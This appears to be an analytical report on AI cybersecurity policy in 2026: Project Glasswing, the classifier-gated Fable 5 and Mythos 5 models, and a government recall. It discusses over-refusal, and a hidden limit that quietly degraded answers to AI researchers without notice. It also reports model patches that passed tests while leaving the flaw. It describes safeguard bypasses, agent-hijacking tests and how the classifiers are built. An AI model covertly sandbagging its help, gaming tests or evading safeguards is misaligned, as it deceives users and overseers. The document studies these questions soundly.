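|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers look after open-source software, often as volunteers. Anthropic sent them 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic and the security firms left many confirmed flaws unreported because they lacked the staff.

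Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 217 fixed flaws, compared with Anthropic's 629. He took his count from Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 4,866 more flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). That puts the fixed share at 4%, compared with 12% by Anthropic's count. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the counts differ because Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while Garrity included only flaws labeled "fixed" in the ledger.

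Both percentages understate the maintainers' speed, because more than half of the reports entered the ledger after Garrity's previous count in September. His 217 fixes would be 9% of the roughly 2,300 reports in the ledger at that time, and Anthropic's 629 would be 27%. Progress was still slow. If maintainers had made all 629 fixes in the seven months after the launch, they would have averaged about 90 a month, and at that pace the other 4,458 reports would take about four years.

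Some of those reports don't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a decision. One project is too small a sample to judge the reports' overall accuracy, and the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But false reports take up maintainers' time, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

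As Cornelißen points out, the ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Those fixes may be the largest benefit, but because they aren't counted, outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 serious flaws the partners found remain unpatched.

AI could also write the patches, but so far not reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both with the looser limits for vetted users, to fix six serious and complex flaws. Few patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the software behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. They chose hard cases, so the models may do better on simpler flaws, but skilled engineers still have to check the results.

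### Most flaws never get exploited

Attackers exploited only about 1% of the more than 40,000 flaws recorded in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026). A long list of unpatched flaws is therefore less alarming than it looks, and fixing a few important ones may prevent most of the harm.

VulnCheck also identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them, or 0.45%. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The evidence is weak, since a 1% rate would mean only about four exploited flaws, and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones. The number would also be low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

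The 1% rate may not last either, since it partly reflects how much work an exploit used to take. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A published fix can show attackers where to look before users have installed it. For the head start to work, defenders have to find the flaw, fix it and get the fix onto people's machines before attackers have a comparable model.

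### How soon comparable models arrived

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, but it took about three weeks. On 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten, and no earlier model had succeeded. With so few attempts, the two results are practically the same.

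This didn't end the head start, because OpenAI restricted what the public could do with GPT-5.5. Attackers would benefit more from a comparable open-weight model, because they could remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, defenders would have until some time between August and November before an open-weight model matched it. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

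An open-weight model soon showed some of the same ability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the same simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation from July. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

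Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed most of the remaining gap. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, and in December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the head start lasted about seven months. That agrees with Barry's separate estimate of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

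The seven-month head start was enough for Mozilla, which controls its own code and fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks. Many volunteer projects needed longer and still had thousands of unresolved reports when the Kimi weights came out. But Anthropic had little influence over the length of the head start once competitors were close behind.

### Who gets to be a defender

Glasswing let a private company decide whose software to protect first. Its launch partners were mostly very large firms, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. A regional hospital or a small software company may face the same attackers but had no access. The US government had some influence too. Axios cites a report that the White House urged Anthropic not to widen access, for national security reasons.

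The best reply is that small organisations mostly run software that someone else maintains. One repair in Linux or Firefox protects every hospital that installs the update, so giving the model to the maintainers helps far more people than giving it to one hospital. Each additional member also creates another opportunity for misuse. Anthropic followed this reasoning when it added about 150 organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

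But this reply covers only shared software, not a small company's own code or badly configured network, and an organisation without security staff may install updates late. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. In October it began offering free scans to open-source projects that sign up (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). The scans reach smaller projects but leave more of the checking to their maintainers.

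Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but the body would still have to decide who gets access first. The results so far are a reason to consider how quickly applicants can fix the flaws they find, as well as how many people depend on their software, and to pay for more maintainers where fixes would be slow.

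## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model with different limits for different users

Project Glasswing kept Mythos Preview's hacking ability from attackers by withholding the whole model from the public. In June 2026 Anthropic tried a narrower restriction, releasing one new model in two versions, according to its launch announcement. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but safety classifiers sent requests about a few dangerous subjects to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer of these limits, and at first only Glasswing members could use it.

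Both versions have the same trained parameters, so they are about equally good at any task the classifiers don't affect. A novelist or an accountant can get nearly everything Mythos 5 offers without being vetted. Both versions cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes two checks on cybersecurity requests. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate, larger language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This saves computing because the larger model runs only on flagged traffic.

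On Claude's website and in its apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then answers in place of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. By default, companies that build Fable 5 into their own software get a refusal with a reason, but they can choose automatic rerouting instead. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers, and frontier AI development.

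Rerouting hurts an honest user less than a refusal would, because the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. When a Business Insider reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online, the system switched to Opus 4.8, which can presumably answer that question about as well as Fable 5 (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026).

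The loss is greater in research. Gene therapies often use the shell of a harmless virus to carry genes into cells. Anthropic found that Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell's assembly, and did so better than specialised protein models. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic doesn't offer it to everyone.

Anthropic also vets users for specific subjects. Glasswing members got Mythos 5 without the cyber limits. A vaccine laboratory has little use for working software exploits, and the separate programme Anthropic planned for selected biologists would lift the biology and chemistry limits but keep the cyber ones.

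Anthropic began storing all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data, to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives. All users lost some privacy as a result, including those whose requests no classifier ever flags.

### Where the cyber classifiers draw the line

After Fable 5 returned from a government-ordered suspension in July, Anthropic published the four categories it uses for cyber requests:

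| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
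| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying past flaws | Allow |

Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk category on purpose. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, which makes it less likely that a dangerous one will. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Some of Fable 5's false positives are errors that better training could remove. Others result from where Anthropic set the threshold, and it can remove those only by accepting a greater risk of missing something dangerous.

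Whether finding a flaw counts as high-risk depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find, and to let it find the rest. This avoids blocking work that attackers could do with other models, but it also means that Anthropic's limits can loosen when a competitor releases a capable model with fewer restrictions.

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, may look for flaws in source code (the text that programmers write) but not in compiled programs (the files that users install), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, and attackers often don't. The rule separates the two groups imperfectly because anyone can read open-source code, but a classifier can apply it more easily because it doesn't have to guess who is asking.

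### How much hacking ability the gate removes

Anthropic ran the new model on a test of writing exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns in jobs that could last 300. The delay is probably because the early steps of writing an exploit look much like ordinary debugging.

Once the classifiers intervene, Opus 4.8 does the work. The ability that the gate withholds from the public is therefore the difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which varies a lot between tasks:

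| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox's code | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards exploits for Chrome's code | 78% | 40% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gate removes most of the model's ability to write Firefox exploits but hardly any of its ability to reproduce known flaws. This suits Anthropic's aim because defenders need to find flaws but seldom need a finished exploit. Determined testers have got past parts of the safeguards, but an automated attacker completed only 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8.

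None of these figures measures harm prevented. To measure that, Anthropic would have to know how many of the people it blocked were attackers, how many of their attacks would have worked, and how many of the attackers did the same damage with another tool. Every attempt in the Chrome test was an exploit, so the test measures how many undisguised attacks the classifiers miss, not how many people in ordinary traffic want to attack.

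The limits have probably also prevented less harm since November, when attackers became able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

### Why rare attackers mean many false alarms

At launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The share of requests flagged may be much lower, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, for example, triggering in 5% of sessions would mean flagging between 0.25% of requests (one per affected session) and 5% (every request in those sessions).

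The average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic rerouted most biology and chemistry requests at launch, so a professional biologist could lose access to Fable 5 for nearly all her work, while most other users never noticed the restriction.

The Anthropic system card also reports that, on Claude's website, Fable 5 refused only 0.49% of harmless questions about sensitive topics. That test counted how often the model declined to engage, so it presumably did not count a refusal when a question was rerouted and Opus 4.8 answered it. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about how much users lose through rerouting.

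Published studies report low false-positive rates for narrower gates. Fable 5's cyber classifiers follow a method that Anthropic calls constitutional classifiers. Researchers write rules about permitted and forbidden content, use a language model to generate examples, and train classifiers on those examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method mainly to questions about chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of artificial attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

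A 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a lightweight check on all traffic with a more compute-intensive check on suspicious conversations, as Fable 5 does. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of its developers' original design. These rates don't apply to Fable 5, because a filter that blocks a few weapons questions has far fewer chances to make a mistake than one that covers most of biology.

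If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a classifier catches 99% of those, even a false-positive rate of 0.38% means that it blocks 38 harmless requests for each dangerous one. In general:

harmless requests blocked per dangerous request blocked = f × (1 − p) ÷ (s × p)

Here f is the false-positive rate, p is the share of requests that are dangerous, and s is the share of dangerous requests that the classifier catches. In the table, s is always 99%.

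| False-positive rate | 1 in 1,000 dangerous | 1 in 10,000 dangerous | 1 in 100,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 5 | 51 |
| 0.38% | 3.8 | 38 | 384 |
| 5% | 50 | 505 | 5,050 |

These numbers depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate and on how rare attackers are, so catching the last 1% of dangerous requests would barely change them. Nobody outside the company can tell which column describes Fable 5's traffic.

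A gate with a large number in the table can still be worth having if the requests it blocks are dangerous enough. If each wrongly rerouted request costs an honest user $1, the gate in the middle of the table breaks even when blocking a dangerous request prevents $38 of harm on average. The gate in the bottom right corner has to prevent $5,050. If the typical dangerous request carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 billion disaster, its expected harm would be $10,000, and even this gate would be worth having.

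The result again depends on displacement. If 60% of the harm the gate blocks happens through another system anyway, the gate prevents only $4,000 of harm per dangerous request and no longer covers its cost. The same displacement would hardly matter for a gate with fewer false alarms. Developers of broad gates therefore have more reason to find out what blocked users do next.

### Narrowing the gate after launch

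Fable 5 came back in July with an extra cyber classifier, which Anthropic had trained in consultation with the US government. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to use one technique that Amazon researchers had reported. The company said it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often.

By Anthropic's account, the new classifier added little safety. The Amazon researchers had used the technique to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers while barely hindering attackers. Its main benefit may have been to reassure the government that Fable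 5 could return.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The release was therefore staged by subject, with programmers getting the model at once while people with biology questions had to wait. The biology classifier became more permissive in August, after Anthropic rewrote its rules with advice from experts and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut biology reroutes by about 85% in the company's tests.

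The 85% is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show what share of biology requests is still rerouted. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally triggers on dangerous and dual-use requests, but gave no miss rate for it or the old one. Reroutes can fall because the classifier is more accurate, because the safety margin is smaller, or both, and only the miss rates would show how much safety Anthropic gave up.

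Students, doctors, and patients who want help with lab results gained most from the revision. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still got a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5, because their harmless work can be very hard to distinguish from weapons research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom. These researchers therefore depend on vetting to get access to the stronger model.

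Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer cyber false positives than Fable 5. The release also gave outsiders a rare measurement of lost benefit, which the blogger paddo (2026) highlighted in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks from fields such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proof, none of them about hacking. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap that Anthropic attributed to the cyber safeguards.

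Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed 5.1 points of Mythos 5.1's 8.6-point lead over it, or more than half. This is a rough estimate, since each score has a standard error of about two points. The loss in the released product may be smaller, because Anthropic ran the test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards. But the result shows that safeguards can lower performance even for people whose work doesn't involve the restricted subject. Anthropic still expected Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards to trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

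Rerouting can also create a risk, because the requests that look most dangerous go to a weaker model. The testing company Gray Swan ran attacks in which an outsider tries to hijack an AI agent through material the agent reads. Citing the system card, paddo reports that in one set of tests, none of the 2,826 responses Fable 5.1 wrote itself resulted in a successful attack, and every successful attack came through a response from the fallback model.

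The comparison is slightly biased against the fallback model because the classifiers had sent it the more suspicious requests. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Fable 5.1 with rerouting behaved slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Refusing requests instead of rerouting them would avoid this problem but hinder honest users more. A developer could also reroute harmless-looking requests and refuse the most suspicious ones, though that would require a classifier good enough to rank requests by how suspicious they are.

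Anthropic kept the split between the two versions when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cyber and biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes. In five months, eligibility for Mythos had widened from Glasswing's members to a much broader range of organisations.

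Some companies can benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs, has run on Mythos 5.1 since September and is available to all of Anthropic's large business customers. They see the flaws it finds but can't give the model their own instructions. This limits how they can use the model without needing a classifier to infer their intent.

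### The limit that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards worked differently from the rest. When a classifier detected work on frontier language models, such as building training systems or designing AI chips, Fable 5 kept answering but gave worse help, without notifying users. Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) helped publicize it.

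*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, reproduces the original text, which lists several ways to weaken the answers, including changing the user's prompt and the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is a share of traffic, so it isn't comparable with the 5% of sessions in which the visible classifiers triggered.

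Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was. One can also reasonably argue that hiding such a limit makes it harder to evade. People who see a notice whenever they trigger a classifier can keep rewording their request until the notice disappears, but if the limit is hidden, they can't easily tell whether they have succeeded.

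But honest users can't tell when a hidden limit has affected their answer either. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another company's model. A researcher who unknowingly gets bad code may spend weeks looking for the mistake, or decide that a promising training method doesn't work. A hidden false positive can therefore do more harm than a refusal. Even people who work on AI but are never affected by the limit have to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

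Hidden gates are also harder to correct. Users complained about the cancer questions within days because they saw a notice that the system had switched models. Without notices, a developer hears about few of its false positives and has to find the rest through its own tests. Outsiders would have found it almost impossible to check the 0.03% estimate.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. It apologised, said that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and arranged for flagged requests to go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with requests about hacking or biology. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also warned users they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Making the limit visible therefore had a drawback, but users could at least tell when it affected them.

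The reversal settled how Anthropic would apply the limit, but not whether the limit should exist. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wished Anthropic had dropped the whole category. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, objected that the limit applied to the wrong people. He argued that if the aim was to slow down self-improving AI, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026).

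Howard's proposal would remove the leading company's advantage but also help rivals catch up, including any with weaker safeguards. By contrast, Anthropic's limit makes Fable 5 less useful to competitors while Anthropic's own researchers can still use the unrestricted model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the limit's purpose is safety or commercial advantage.

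## The June 2026 recall: an order that switched two models off for everyone

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone.

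The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Meanwhile OpenAI, at the government's request, gave its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers before releasing them to the public.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
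|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Public | Project Glasswing members | Not released |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations | Preview customers |
| 1–8 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Preview customers |
| 9 July | Public | Approved US organisations | Public |

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

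In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

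According to Anthropic, the government told it at 1 p.m. on Friday to take the models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the licence requirement immediately. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

As written, the order covered only people who were neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so Americans could have kept using Fable 5. It applied both inside and outside the US, and barred even a French engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices from using the model.

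To apply the order this way, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality. It already barred people in China from its products, but it could not determine nationality from an internet connection, which reveals only roughly where someone is. Many people also reached the models through other companies' software, and those companies would have had to check their own staff and customers too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, points out that requests can come from a company's internal tools or from autonomous agents.

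A company can enforce a rule against only some users if it can tell who they are. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, and under such a threat a company that can't tell has little choice but to refuse everyone.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. Even with perfect passport checks, the order would have cut off a British hospital while letting an American criminal keep Fable 5. The distinction by nationality came from export-control law, which Congress and the Commerce Department designed for identifiable items passing from one party to another, as a commentary in Tech Policy Press noted. Lawyers doubt that the law covers people who only send requests to a model on American servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that similar access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends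 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

However, Anthropic could sort requests by subject, as its classifiers already did. A temporary block on all programming requests would have left Fable 5 working for novelists and accountants. Officials had some reason to distrust this option, since Amazon had just found a way around those classifiers. But a filter that blocks a whole subject leaves fewer gaps than one meant to block only the dangerous requests within it.

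The partial return on 26 June worked because the government chose a distinction that Anthropic could enforce. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic only had to recognise an organisation's account, without checking each employee's nationality.

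As a result, Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could choose who used Mythos 5, but the safety of Fable 5 depended on classifiers that the government didn't yet trust.

### A cyber weapon or a minor bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that White House officials called the order a last resort after hours of talks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

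In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, describing the flaws that Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. It also objected that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem. In later tests, Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws.

Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. Anthropic said researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing unit, had found Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

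The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of what Amazon demonstrated. But a bypass may be able to do more than a demonstration shows. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, which writes exploits far better than older models. If the bypass had worked on harder tasks, comparisons with weaker models on easy ones would have been irrelevant. Anthropic reported that the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, and the government published no contrary finding.

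Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved for access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China.

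That dispute could explain why the order included Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use and which didn't depend on the safeguards Amazon had bypassed. It would not explain a ban on all foreigners, since the government could have asked Anthropic to remove the organisations it objected to. According to one source, Anthropic had already cut off a telecoms company when asked.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

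Two weeks after the recall, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners because its abilities were similar to those of Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The request was narrower than the recall, and nobody outside OpenAI was relying on the model yet.

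According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers got access when the preview began on 26 June, and that OpenAI didn't name them. CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington. The public release followed on 9 July.

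OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer networks. It agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he didn't describe them (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made GPT‑5.6 safer.

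The list was easy to enforce because OpenAI was starting with no outside users, and admitting 20 known customers is much simpler than finding the foreign customers among millions of existing ones. It also did less damage, since nobody lost a tool they had already built into their work. OpenAI could use the preview to learn where its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, while Anthropic learned nothing from customers' use of a model that was switched off. Still, 20 customers chosen for their trustworthiness are unlikely to reveal how criminals would misuse a model.

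The limit distinguished between users but not between models. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and the preview rule kept all of them from the public. OpenAI described the middle one, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Unless Terra was much better at hacking than its general performance suggests, withholding it denied the public a cheaper product and did little for safety.

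Approving customers individually also gives officials power over which companies get a commercial advantage. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that appointees were making the choice with no law, process or oversight. A White House official replied that the government hadn't required or granted any permission and that companies decide when to release their models, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's statement to the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process. The blunt order against Anthropic probably made OpenAI more willing to accept the narrower request.

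### What the recall cost and what it may have prevented

Fable 5 was off for a little over 18 days. Approved US organisations were without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer. Quartz (2026) reported on 9 July that Mythos 5 was still restricted to a small number of American organisations.

Nobody has published a count of the people affected. Anthropic wrote of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is probably how many could have used Fable 5 in its first three days, not how many did. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most users lost only what Fable 5 offered over Opus 4.8, as if the classifiers had rerouted every request. Glasswing members also lost only part of their advantage if they could still use Mythos Preview.

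Some businesses lost much more. Software that called Fable 5 directly could stop working until someone switched it to another model. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government and told the court that the shutdown was eroding its viability, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

Other harms may outlast the shutdown. European politicians took the shutdown as proof that Washington could switch off technology their countries depend on. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls lead foreign buyers to look for other suppliers, even inferior ones. Developers may also become less willing to tell the government about dangers they find if the likely response is a ban. These effects could be larger than the loss of 18 days' use, but they are much harder to measure.

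The benefit is even less certain. No source documents an attack that used the bypass. If Anthropic is right about weaker models, attackers lost almost nothing by switching to one. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, adds that around the time of the ban, Moonshot and another Chinese company released capable models that anyone could download. He thinks the order may have gained some "friction and time", but not safety.

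The clearest change was that Fable 5 came back with an extra cyber classifier. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers computing power and earlier access to its strongest models.

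Whether to credit the shutdown with these changes depends on the disputed calls of 12 June. If Amodei refused to fix the bypass, as Sacks says, the order may have been the only way to get the classifier quickly. If Anthropic would have fixed it without the order, it could have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online.

### When a fast, blunt stop is worth having

In an emergency, shutting a model off for everyone can be better than a more precise restriction that takes weeks to design. Anthropic switched off two models within five hours of receiving the letter. The company could later switch them back on, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

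Suppose a shutdown costs users $1 million a day, and a dangerous bypass would cause $50 million of harm a day. If the shutdown prevents all of this harm, it is worthwhile if the bypass has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. If attackers could do 60% of the damage with other models, the chance has to be above 5%. Officials who have just heard an alarming report may reasonably put it higher than that. But if several days of testing bring the chance below the threshold, they should end the shutdown, even though the harm they fear is as large as before. Thin evidence can therefore justify a weekend shutdown more easily than an 18-day one.

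Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect more sudden jumps in capability, some of them harder for the government to handle. Companies can repair software within weeks, but vaccines and protective stockpiles take much longer, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want officials to prepare tests and standards in advance so that they have options other than a crackdown.

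Officials had no published criteria in June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, whether his department had tested them by the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). An unnamed official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government, but did not say how that level would be measured. According to press accounts, officials also wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible for any current model.

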